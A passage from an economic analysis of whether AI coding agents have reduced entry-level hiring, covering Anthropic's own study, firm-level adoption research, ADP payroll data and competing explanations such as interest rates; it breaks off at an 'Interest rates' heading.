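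Anthropic can afford experienced people. Its advertisement for a *Staff+ Research Scientist, Multi-Agent*, a post above the usual senior grade, offers $500,000 to $850,000 a year. High pay could explain a fall in the junior share only if Anthropic also became more attractive to senior applicants over the period, which is plausible for a company that tripled in size and was approaching a stock-market listing. A fast-growing firm may also prefer people who can work unsupervised from the start, because its existing staff have little time to train anyone.

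These explanations would not apply to the rest of the industry. When Anthropic hires a senior engineer from another company, that company loses one and may need to promote or hire a replacement. Employers can't all shift towards experienced people in this way unless the number of experienced people grows.

Some of the evidence points to agents. Junior numbers grew more slowly in the jobs where employees used Claude for more complex work, whereas a general rise in Anthropic's appeal should have affected most technical jobs. Managers also gave AI as their reason, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, has publicly given the same account. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* quotes him as saying that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", because Claude now does much of the work of running experiments, for which experienced researchers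 once needed large teams.

The timing links the shift to agents less clearly. Advertisements for juniors fell most sharply around the time that engineers' output began to rise rapidly. But the junior share is measured from early 2025, and any fall during that year came before managers began to discuss needing fewer juniors. Agents probably caused a substantial part of the shift, but the study can't show how much.

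### Outside critics

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since showing that it needed fewer beginners would help it sell its agents. It published the study on 16 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November (McQue, 2026, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*).

The Guardian asked outside researchers about the study, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) includes their comments. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said the study was written from the perspective of "a company that wants to sell shares" and that no outside auditor had assessed it. These objections weaken the study's explanations more than its counts. Managers at a company that sells AI may be too ready to credit AI for their decisions. Personnel records leave little room for interpretation about how many juniors joined,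 though Anthropic chose which figures to publish and which dates to compare.

Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "shortsighted" to move software work to AI while hiring fewer beginners. Like Baker, Hochstein worries about where future senior engineers would come from. Baker also thought it strange to describe human attention as a bottleneck.

Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University found that, in the wider labour market, conditions in AI-exposed jobs worsened before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Frank also suggested that employers may be correcting for pandemic overhiring, or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Those two explanations fit Anthropic poorly because it was expanding throughout.

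### Evidence from other companies

The attention bottleneck also appears in research from outside Anthropic. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 firms and estimated the effects of AI coding tools from differences in when the firms adopted them. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment. With agents, the obstacle was code review, which took longer, drew more comments and sent more changes back for revision. Faster coding may therefore change staffing at an ordinary firm less than Anthropic's experience suggests.

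Anthropic's later *Working with AI* (2026), which shares three of the study's four authors, drew on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two companies described someone losing a job because their position was eliminated. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned.

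Neely warns that a seller interviewing its own customers provides "a signal rather than a census". Companies that pay for Claude have probably found more uses for it than those that don't, so two-thirds is likely too high for employers in general. The interviews do suggest that AI can reduce hiring at companies without Anthropic's pay or growth. One of them decided it could manage without junior analysts because executives could now use AI to query its databases themselves. Neely points out that junior analysts learned what to question in the results by writing those queries and defending them.

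## Why junior work is automated first

Firms that adopt AI have cut back on hiring juniors, even though experiments suggest that AI should make beginners more attractive to employers. AI raised the productivity of customer-support staff by about 14% on average and helped novices most, and field experiments with software developers also found larger gains among the less experienced. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) try to explain this contrast in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, and they test their explanation on US firms in the latest version, from May 2026.

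Their answer starts from a gap in the experiments, which measure how much AI helps a novice do a task but can't show whether an employer with AI would still pay a novice to do it.

### Ten tasks and two workers

Hosseini and Lichtinger rank a firm's tasks from simplest to most complex. Juniors do the tasks below some level of complexity and seniors do the rest, because seniors cost more per hour and their skill advantage grows with complexity. AI changes the amount of junior work through displacement, productivity and reallocation effects.

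Suppose a team has ten tasks a week. A junior does tasks 1 to 6, which take six hours each, and a senior does tasks 7 to 10, which take nine hours each. The senior costs twice as much per hour as the junior.

The displacement effect is the work that people lose when AI does a whole task. AI starts with the simplest tasks, so if it takes over tasks 1 and 2, the junior loses 12 hours of work and the senior loses none.

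The productivity effect is the change in the labour needed for the tasks that people still do. Suppose AI makes the junior 50% more productive and the senior 20% more productive. Each of the junior's remaining tasks then takes four hours instead of six, and each of the senior's takes seven and a half instead of nine. If the firm needs the same amount of each task as before, the junior has less work to do.

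The reallocation effect helps the junior, who may be able to take over one of the senior's tasks by using AI. Suppose task 7 would take the junior 21 hours without AI and 14 hours with it. Those 14 hours cost the firm as much as seven of the senior's, so it gives the task to the junior. But if the task would take the junior 24 hours without AI and 16 with it, the 16 hours cost as much as eight of the senior's, and the senior keeps the task.

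| | Junior's hours | Senior's hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 36 | 36 |
| After displacement | 24 | 36 |
| After displacement and productivity | 16 | 30 |
| If task 7 also moves to the junior | 30 | 22.5 |

AI helps the junior more than the senior on every task, as in the experiments. Without reallocation, the junior still loses more than half of the work and the senior only a sixth, but with reallocation the senior loses more. Which of them loses more therefore depends on how many junior tasks AI takes over, how much more it helps juniors than seniors, and how quickly juniors fall behind on harder tasks.

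The productivity effect also depends on how easily the firm can substitute one task for another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. Suppose AI makes juniors 1 + *δ* times as productive and cuts the cost of a unit of the firm's output to *c* times its old level. The junior labour needed for each remaining task is then multiplied by *c*^*σ* × (1 + *δ*)^(*σ* − 1).

The example assumes that *σ* is zero, which gives 1/1.5, or two-thirds. At any value up to 1, AI reduces the junior labour needed. Above 1, AI can either increase or reduce it. At *σ* = 2, the same 50% gain would raise junior hours by about a fifth if costs fell by 10%, but reduce them by 4% if costs fell by 20%. Demirer and colleagues estimate *σ* at 0.25 for successive steps of software production, which suggests that AI reduces junior work in engineering.

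The framework holds the firm's output fixed, so it leaves out any extra work that cheaper software brings in. It also assumes that AI takes over only junior tasks, which is open to question. Wang and colleagues found that adverts for senior jobs contained more work that AI could greatly speed up than adverts for junior jobs did, although speeding up a task is different from taking it over. Hosseini and Lichtinger examined a week of conversations with Claude from November 2025, which Anthropic had sorted by task. Among the conversations that Anthropic could classify, users delegated the task in about 52% of those in occupations with mostly junior staff and about 40% of those in occupations with mostly senior staff. In the rest, they worked through the task with Claude or learned from it.

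### Identifying adopters

Economists have long studied skill-biased technological change, in which a technology such as the computer raises demand for some education levels or occupations over others. Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for a seniority bias within firms, where junior and senior engineers may hold the same degree. They used LinkedIn résumés and job adverts collected by Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company. The résumés cover about 65 million workers in all occupations at 281,111 US firms from 2015 to early 2025. Revelio assigns each job one of seven seniority grades based on the job and the worker's career history and age. Hosseini and Lichtinger count the lowest two grades as junior and the rest as senior.

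They count a firm as an adopter if it posted at least one job advert for someone to build generative AI into its work. They searched nearly 199 million adverts for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", then used a language model to pick out the 131,845 that were for such jobs. These came from 10,433 firms, which make up 3.7% of the firms in the sample but employ 16% of its workers.

A simple comparison of firms that have adopted AI with those that haven't would reveal little about AI's effects, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Adopters have 546 employees on average, compared with 108 at other firms, and juniors make up 41% of their staff, compared with 55%. About half of adopters are in information or professional services.

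### Difference-in-differences

Hosseini and Lichtinger compared changes over time, using a method called difference-in-differences. Studies by Wilmers et al. and He et al. applied the same idea to individual engineers. For example, if the number of juniors falls from 100 to 95 at firms that adopt AI and rises from 100 to 104 at other firms, the changes are −5 and +4, and the difference between them is −9. Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that affected all firms equally, such as a weak economy. The result is the effect of AI only if the two groups would have changed alike without it. Researchers can't observe that, so they check whether the groups changed alike beforehand.

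Junior employment followed the same path at adopters and other firms from 2015 to the end of 2022. It fell at adopters from the first quarter of 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment had grown faster at adopters than at other firms since 2015, and that trend did not change after 2022.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors at the same firm, because a shock unrelated to adoption should have affected both. Junior employment at adopters again fell by about 9%, this time relative to senior employment. Within adopters, junior employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by roughly 7% relative to the least exposed. Junior employment was steady for two years before a firm's first integration advert, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after two years.

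### Fewer hires and narrower adverts

Almost all of the fall came from reduced hiring. After 2022, adopters hired about four fewer juniors a quarter, relative to other firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger call this a reduction of about 80%, but they divide by the average for all firms, 5.1 junior hires a quarter. Adopters are much larger and hired about 30 people a quarter, half of them juniors, so the reduction was closer to 27% of their own junior hiring.

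About 1.1 fewer juniors left the average adopter each quarter, which offset part of the fall in hiring. The net loss of 2.9 a quarter comes to about 17 people over six quarters, or about 8% of the roughly 225 juniors at an average adopter, which is close to the main estimate. Promotions rose too little to matter. Junior hiring fell at adopters in every sector the study examined, from manufacturing to health care, while senior hiring held steady or rose slightly.

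To see whether the work itself had changed, Hosseini and Lichtinger matched 355,013 adverts from 1,000 firms to a standard US list of 19,265 work tasks. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, AI-exposed tasks became less common in adopters' junior adverts, relative to other firms' adverts. The change in how often a task appeared was 15 to 17 percentage points lower for the most exposed tasks than for the least exposed, but this result was statistically significant at the 5% level in only one of four versions. Exposed tasks still appeared in junior adverts. There was no similar decline in senior adverts, and no sign that tasks that had mostly appeared in senior adverts moved into junior ones.

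Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, provide firmer evidence that employers respond to the task rather than to the worker's age. In mid-2026 they asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. Half the managers, chosen at random, read that the work was standardised, and the rest read that it required judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. If AI reduced junior hiring only by making each junior more productive, the kind of task should have made little difference. These are stated intentions, though, and firms may act differently when they have a real post to fill.

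Economy-wide job adverts offer less support for a seniority bias. EIG's *Looking for the Ladder*, a think-tank analysis, found that junior and senior adverts in the most exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI?* (Audoly, Guerin and Topa, 2026) found little sign that AI had caused a distinct fall in adverts for exposed occupations. But these totals combine AI adopters with all other firms, and adopters account for only 16% of employment, so a change in their hiring could easily be missed.

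### Interest rates and university prestige

US interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, and firms that adopted AI might be the kind that cut junior jobs when borrowing becomes expensive. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested this by checking whether firms that later adopted AI shrank more than others in the quarter after unexpected changes in interest-rate policy between 2015 and 2021. After a surprise tightening, total employment at these firms grew slightly more than elsewhere, and junior employment showed no clear difference. The same held over periods of up to two years. However, rates moved much less between 2015 and 2021 than in 2022 and 2023, so the test doesn't rule out a different response to a much larger shock.

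The main comparison of juniors with seniors also controls for each group's separate trend in each industry, so a slump in junior jobs across the technology sector would not by itself produce the result.

Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment at firms that adopted AI fell most for graduates of mid-ranked universities and least for those from the top and bottom groups. They had a language model rate universities from 1, for institutions such as Harvard, to 5, for the least selective. Exposure to AI explains part of the pattern, because graduates of less prestigious universities tend to have less exposed jobs. It can't explain why the top group did better than the middle, since the top group's jobs were the most exposed. Employers may hire top graduates for more complex work or as future leaders, but the study didn't test either idea.

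### What the comparison leaves out

A firm counts as a non-adopter if its staff use ChatGPT but it hasn't advertised for someone to integrate AI. This should make the measured gap between adopters and non-adopters too small, because some non-adopters have also changed. Hosseini and Lichtinger repeated the analysis with a wider definition that also counts firms where a worker's own profile describes integrating AI. This raised the number of adopters nearly fourfold, to 38,441, and the fall was about the same.

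Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't also fails to estimate AI's effect on junior employment across the whole economy. If juniors turned away by adopters find work at other firms, total employment may barely change, but the gap between the two groups will widen because adopters hire fewer juniors and the other firms hire more. If AI cut junior hiring equally at every firm, the comparison would show no effect.

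Firms also chose whether to adopt AI, and Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, show that this can badly distort comparisons between adopters and other firms. They studied 5,414 large firms that already used GitHub, which is owned by Dillon's employer, Microsoft. Firms that later bought GitHub's Copilot coding assistant had hired unusually fast in 2021, before it went on sale to companies in January 2023, so comparing them with other firms before and after ChatGPT's release would make AI appear to have cut technical hiring by 10% but raised technical employment by 7%. Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters had no such boom in junior employment, which makes this error less likely in their study.

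Raymond and Dillon avoided the problem by using the dates of contract reviews. Large firms find it easier to buy new software when they are already reviewing a supplier's contract, and GitHub had set these dates before Copilot's launch. The researchers compared firms that had reached their review with firms still waiting for theirs. A year after the review, firms were about 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot and hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. If the reviews affected hiring only through Copilot, the firms that bought it because of a review cut quarterly technical hiring by about 29%, with an uncertainty range from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. Departures did not increase.

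Unlike Hosseini and Lichtinger's, the study also covers engineers specifically. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while the number of experienced engineers hired did not change. Firms became choosier about those experienced hires, who had about 1.3 more years of experience than before. Junior hiring held up in technical jobs with little coding, such as cybersecurity. This fits displacement well, since hiring fell only where a job was both junior and mostly coding.

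Other firm-level studies have found different results. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Danish research that found no link between employers' adoption of AI and a decline among early-career workers. It also cites a study in which firms with Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers. Early Copilot buyers were growing fast, which could explain their extra hiring but not the Danish result.

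### Cutting hiring in advance

The fall began too early for AI to have taken over much work. In early 2023, ChatGPT was a few months old, and coding agents like those that rewrote Bun did not exist. Payroll data show similar timing, which SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, calls "somewhat surprising" because AI models could do so little in 2022.

Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms acted on what they expected AI to do. Their model has two periods. A firm hires in the first, and in the second it may have to dismiss people whose work AI has taken over. If dismissals are costly, the firm counts that cost when it decides whom to hire. A new worker must produce at least

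*w* + *h* + *βφ*

in the first period to be worth hiring, where *w* is pay, *h* the cost of hiring, *φ* the cost of a dismissal and *β* a discount for costs that come later. A firm that expects no dismissals leaves out the last term.

For example, suppose a junior costs $100,000 a year to employ and $10,000 to hire, and a later dismissal would cost $30,000. With a discount factor of 0.95, the expected dismissal adds $28,500 to the cost of hiring. The firm used to hire any junior who would produce at least $110,000 in the first year, but now requires $138,500. It no longer hires juniors who would produce an amount between those two figures, even though AI can't yet do any of their work. It keeps its existing juniors, because dismissing them now would mean paying the dismissal cost sooner.

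The model leaves out people who quit or are promoted. In the hypothetical firm of 100 engineers, a fifth of the juniors left the junior ranks each year. Such a firm could keep hiring juniors until AI was ready, then stop, and its junior staff would shrink by more than a third in two years without dismissals. Early cuts make the most sense for firms that expect automation to be fast and extensive, or that need a long time to recover the cost of training a beginner.

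There is some direct evidence of such expectations. Mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors tripled between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2023. In May 2023, IBM's chief executive said the company expected to pause hiring for about 7,800 jobs that AI could replace in the coming years. A hiring pause is exactly what the model predicts. Dropbox and Meta, two of Hosseini and Lichtinger's other examples, fit the model less well because both dismissed thousands of people or a large share of their staff at once.

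The timing of adoption gives mixed evidence on whether firms cut junior hiring in anticipation of AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger's monthly counts imply that fewer than a fifth of their adopters had posted an integration advert by the end of March 2023. The fall in junior employment therefore began before most of these firms had adopted AI by the study's measure. That fits cuts made in advance, but it would also fit some other shock to large, technology-heavy firms. Yet if firms had been cutting since early 2023, those that first advertised in 2024 should have had fewer juniors before the advert, and the comparison by advert date found no such decline. Firms might instead have cut hiring after starting an AI project because they expected it to succeed. Hosseini and Lichtinger say their data can't test this directly. Raymond and Dillon can't separate expectations from actual gains either, but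 hiring in their study fell gradually as firms rolled out Copilot, which suggests that experience with the tool played some part.

### Whether the cuts could reverse

Hosseini and Lichtinger point out that the fall in junior employment may be temporary if firms overestimated how soon AI could do junior work. Those firms would find the work undone and start hiring again. The study's data end in March 2025, before the most capable agents arrived.

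Agents have since met those expectations for routine coding. During Raymond and Dillon's study period, which ended in mid-2025, Copilot mainly suggested code and answered questions about it. By April 2026, agents were writing most of the code at the company He and colleagues studied, and Anthropic's managers wanted fewer juniors because Claude could already do routine coding. A firm that stopped hiring junior programmers in 2023 because it expected AI to do routine coding acted about three years early, but agents' current abilities give it little reason to reverse that decision.

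It is harder to judge whether AI has met expectations about whole jobs. People still do much of the review and decide whether to release the software. A firm may still be disappointed if it expected AI to replace everything a junior employee does, including asking a beginner's questions and doing odd jobs that no advert mentions. Hosseini and Lichtinger's figures also include many other occupations, and progress in coding doesn't show that AI has met expectations in those.

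Managers don't seem to have changed their minds. In Rost and Stephany's summer 2026 survey, two-thirds of respondents used AI at least several times a week. On average they expected it to reduce their hiring of beginners over the next two years.

They also expected to hire fewer experienced workers, though the effect was smaller. Rost and Stephany had predicted the opposite because they thought firms would want more experts to supervise AI. In the ten-task example, the senior avoids being displaced only while AI has not reached task 7. The Bun rewrite, which would once have needed engineers who knew the code well, suggests that agents have already passed that point on some projects.

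## What payroll records show about young developers

Payroll records measure employment more directly than job adverts or surveys of managers do. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to track employment by age and occupation up to June 2026. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. They present this gap as an early sign that AI may be affecting jobs, not as an estimate of how many jobs AI has removed.

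### The payroll sample

ADP runs payrolls for firms that employ more than 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied full-time workers under 70 at the firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. That left 3.5 to 5 million people a month. A sample this large matters because young developers are a small group. The Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate, includes only 23 to 48 developers aged 22 to 25 a month, and its estimates for such groups often jump by 20% or more from one month to the next.

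ADP's researchers match more than 7,000 job titles to standard occupations. About 30% of workers have no title on record, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues filled in missing titles where they could from the same worker's records in other months. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 12% with these titles filled in and by 8% without them.

The sample over-represents large firms and manufacturers and includes hardly any firms with fewer than ten employees. It also leaves out start-ups founded after January 2021, because it includes only firms that appear in every month. A young developer who joined a new company instead of an established one would therefore seem to be missing from the workforce. Employment in the sample grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice as fast as employment nationwide.

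### Ranking occupations by exposure

The main exposure scores come from Eloundou and colleagues, who rated the tasks in each occupation with the help of GPT-4. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need additional software to do so, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score combines those of its tasks, so an occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which four scored 1, four 0.5 and two 0, would score 0.6.

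Brynjolfsson and colleagues then sorted occupations by exposure into five groups, each with a fifth of the occupations. Software developers are in the most exposed group, with accountants, receptionists and customer service representatives. Lawyers and graphic designers are in the group below, nurses and lorry drivers in the middle, and cleaners and plumbers in the least exposed group. In a similar sample that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses for its monthly dashboard, the most exposed group had 38% of the workers in November 2022 and the least exposed had 6%.

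A high score means AI could speed up much of the work, but not that it can do the job alone or that employers will want fewer people to do it.

### The 19% gap

Across all ages, the records show no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment in the most exposed group of occupations rose by about 4%, compared with 6% in the whole sample.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. Had employment there grown as it did elsewhere, there would have been 110. The shortfall is

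1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.19, or 19%.

The 19% gap is larger than the actual fall in exposed occupations, which was 11%. The rest reflects growth in less exposed occupations, and some of that growth may come from people who would otherwise have entered exposed ones. If a graduate who would have become a programmer trains as a nurse instead, exposed occupations lose one worker and less exposed occupations gain one, so the gap counts the same person twice. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%.

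Employment among workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10%, so whatever held back younger workers did not hold back everyone in these jobs.

The fall also varied by region. In the most exposed group of occupations, young workers' employment fell by about 21% in the West and 13% in the Northeast, but by 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. It fell by about 19% in the states with the most Claude use per worker. Greater use of AI could explain this pattern, but so could a slump in the technology industry, much of which is in the West.

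A national survey shows a much smaller gap than ADP's records do. From 2022 to 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed group grew 13.2 percentage points less than in the least exposed group in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, it grew only 2.2 points less, and that smaller gap could be due to chance. In professional, information and financial services, however, the gaps are similar, at 23.1 points in the ADP sample and 21.3 in the survey. Many developers work in this sector, so the payroll results are probably more reliable for them than for young workers in general.

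### Software developers by age

Employment has fallen more among young developers than among young workers across all highly exposed jobs. According to ADP Research, in July 2025 employment of developers aged 22 to 25 was 20% below its peak in late 2022. Over roughly the same period, employment of that age group fell by 6% across all highly exposed jobs and by nearly 11% in customer service. Employment of developers aged 26 to 30 was mostly flat, and employment of older developers grew.

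In slides for a January 2026 conference, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) again gave a 20% fall for the youngest developers, using data up to September 2025. The August 2026 revision of their paper extends the series to June 2026, but only in a chart without printed values. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard, last updated on 22 July, shows large declines for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth for the rest. The headline of Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026), from October, also gives a 20% fall. This is probably the 2025 figure repeated rather than a sign that the decline has stopped.

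The modest decline among slightly older developers may be a delayed effect of earlier cuts. If firms hired fewer 23-year-olds in 2023, they have fewer 26-year-olds in 2026, even if they treat applicants of 26 as before. In that case, the shortage of juniors has begun to move up through the profession. But the change is weak evidence of such a delay, because the economists improved their matching of job titles between the two dates, and firms may also have begun to hire fewer people in their late twenties.

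### Fewer hires

To find out whether the gap came from hiring or from departures, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated hiring and separation rates over twelve months.

Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 at all ages and levels of exposure to AI, in what economists call a "low hire, low fire" labour market. Young workers in highly exposed jobs saw their separation rate drop by no less than those in jobs with little exposure, which suggests that firms have not been dismissing them because of AI. But a gap in hiring between exposed and less exposed young workers opened after 2022.

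Lower hiring shrinks the youngest group quickly because people age out of it. Suppose a firm employs 100 developers, spread evenly over ages 22 to 25. Each year 25 turn 26 and perhaps ten more leave the firm, so it needs 35 new young developers to stay at 100. If it hires only 30, it has 95 a year later without dismissing anyone. A general hiring slowdown would therefore reduce employment most among the youngest workers even without AI. A slowdown alone would not explain why hiring of young workers fell more in exposed occupations, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that people in those jobs tend to enter the labour market later, so their employment at these ages depends more on new hiring.

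Layoffs may still matter in some places. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in jobs exposed to AI. But the payroll results fit a wider pattern described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), in which AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment.

### Automating and complementary uses

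A developer can hand a task to AI or use AI to do it better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated these uses with the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies conversations with Claude and matches them to occupations. A conversation counts as automation if the user delegates a whole task or keeps pasting in error messages until Claude fixes the code. It counts as complementary if the user refines a draft with Claude, asks it to explain something or has it check finished work.

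They then estimated how employment changed between November 2022 and June 2026 in occupations with more of each kind of use, holding the other kind and total use constant. The table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each kind, roughly the difference between an average occupation and one well above average.

| Age | More automating use | More complementary use |
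|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8% | +1.6% |
| 26–30 | −3.6% | +1.0% |
| 31–34 | −1.7% | +1.4% |
| 35–40 | −1.4% | +0.4% |
| 41–49 | −0.8% | +2.4% |
| 50 and over | −0.6% | +1.5% |

Only the effects of automating use below age 31 and of complementary use at ages 41 to 49 are statistically significant at the 5% level. When the analysis used conversations from late 2025 and early 2026, the effect of automating use at ages 22 to 25 was similar, at −8.4%.

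This is the study's most direct evidence about how AI might reduce junior employment, because it links the decline to delegation and not just to the presence of AI. But the conversations date from 2025 and 2026, while the decline began in 2023, so some firms may have delegated more to AI because they already had fewer juniors. The index also covers only Claude, and many of the occupations with little complementary use hardly used Claude at all.

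Brynjolfsson and colleagues also had a language model rate how much 7,514 job titles rely on codified and tacit knowledge. Employment of the youngest workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while employment of older workers grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. This fits the idea that AI has mastered what beginners learn from textbooks but not what seniors learn from practice. However, the result for codified knowledge is no longer statistically significant once they account for how many workers in an occupation have degrees, so the ratings may partly measure education.

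### Pay

Base pay followed similar trends in occupations more and less exposed to AI, so employers who want fewer beginners have not responded by lowering it. Starting pay for young recruits also shows no obvious relationship with exposure.

Developers are a slight exception. After ChatGPT appeared, base pay grew somewhat faster for those aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, though the difference later shrank. This may not mean that young developers became more valuable, since average pay also rises if firms stop hiring the lowest-paid beginners. ADP's measure leaves out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a developer's income, so employers could have cut total pay without changing these figures.

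### From 13% to 19%

The study's headline number has risen with each version, but the economists also changed what it measures:

| Version | Data up to | Headline gap | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Adjusted for changes at each firm |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Adjusted for changes at each firm |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Simple comparison |

The August 2025 version and the November version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) compared young workers in different occupations within the same firm, so a firm that cut all its young staff by the same proportion did not add to the gap. The 2026 version simply compares 89 with 110. On that measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025. The change of measure therefore accounts for two points of the rise from 13% to 19%, and the other four come from the gap widening over the next eleven months.

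That widening is still substantial. *"It's not going away"* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that young workers' employment in highly exposed occupations fell by 2.8% in the year to April 2024 and has fallen by more than 4% a year since. Fortune (2026) reported that the gap was growing by roughly half a percentage point a month, slightly more than the published figures of 15% and 19% imply.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the filters from August 2025 to the new data, the estimated fall in the most exposed group of occupations shrank from the original 11.7 log points to 5.3 (about 5%) and was no longer statistically significant. In the next group, the estimated fall grew slightly, from 10.5 to 12.8 log points. The economists attribute this sensitivity to their improved matching of job titles and the filling of gaps. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI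 Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they concede that the sensitivity raises "legitimate questions" about AI's role and about how far the results apply outside the sample. Developers are in the most exposed group, where the estimate weakened, but that group also includes many other occupations.

### Job-finding and unemployment

In March 2026 Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic looked for the same pattern in the Current Population Survey. They measured exposure by what people already use Claude for, not by what AI could do in principle. A task counts if a language model could speed it up and people often use Claude for it at work. Automated use gets full weight and complementary use gets half. Computer programmers were the most exposed, with Claude covering 75% of their tasks.

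One study compared the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with the 30% who had no measured exposure. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment had not risen statistically significantly more in the exposed group than in the unexposed group. The method could have detected a relative increase of about one percentage point, so the result rules out a large relative increase but not a small one. Unemployment among exposed workers aged 22 to 25 was also flat.

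Job-finding had changed more. The share of young workers starting a job in an unexposed occupation held steady at about 2% a month. The share starting one in the most exposed occupations fell visibly from 2024. Its average since ChatGPT's release was 14% lower than in 2022, a drop that was only just statistically significant. Massenkoff and McCrory found no such fall among workers over 25.

This 14% is a fall in the rate at which people start jobs, while the 19% in the payroll study is a gap in the number employed, which builds up over years of lower hiring. The two findings support each other because they come from separate data and both concern hiring of the young. But the people who did not start exposed jobs may have stayed in their old ones, found other work or returned to education. People also often misreport job changes in surveys.

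McCrory's July summary again found no relative rise in unemployment, and Lichtenberg reports that he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year. One of his reasons was that Claude does not handle all the tasks of even one occupation on the US government's standard list. This is a good argument that whole occupations will not disappear, but it is less reassuring for juniors. In the ten-task example, people still did eight of the ten tasks, but the junior lost more than half of their work.

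### New graduates

A hiring slowdown should affect recent graduates first. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined their unemployment rate in June, July and August 2026, when many were looking for a first job. The rate did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. It excludes people who want a job but have stopped looking. Including them made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but it still had not risen significantly. These figures cover graduates in all subjects, so the average could hide a rise among computing graduates alone.

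Results by degree subject look worse. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that among new graduates in the most AI-exposed subjects, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%. Part of the loss came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thinks new research linking subjects to employment and pay strengthens the evidence that AI plays a role, but a correction in technology hiring remains another possible cause.

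Both results can be true. A computing graduate who can't find a programming job may take a worse-paid one in another field, and so never appear in the unemployment figures. Software companies would still have one fewer beginner who might have become a senior engineer.

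## Whether AI caused the fall in junior hiring

US employers cut back on hiring young workers for AI-exposed jobs after 2022, but AI was not the only thing that changed around then. Interest rates rose steeply, technology firms ended a hiring boom, and a new tax rule made software developers more expensive. Many firms also kept the remote work they had adopted in the pandemic. Each possible cause should have left a different pattern:

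| Possible cause | When junior employment should fall | Who should lose most |
|---|---|---|
| AI | From 2023, faster as the tools improve | Beginners in exposed jobs, at firms that use AI |
| Higher interest rates | From 2022, easing as rates fall | All ages, where firms depend on borrowing |
| Over-hiring in 2021 and 2022 | From 2022 until staffing is back to normal | All ages, in technology |
| Tax rule on research costs | From 2022 to 2025 | Developers of all ages |
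| Remote work | From 2020 | Beginners in jobs people can do from home |
| Offshoring | Gradually | Workers whose tasks firms can send abroad |
| More computing graduates | No fall in employment | Graduates looking for a first job |
| General hiring slowdown | From 2022 | Newcomers in every occupation |

### Interest rates

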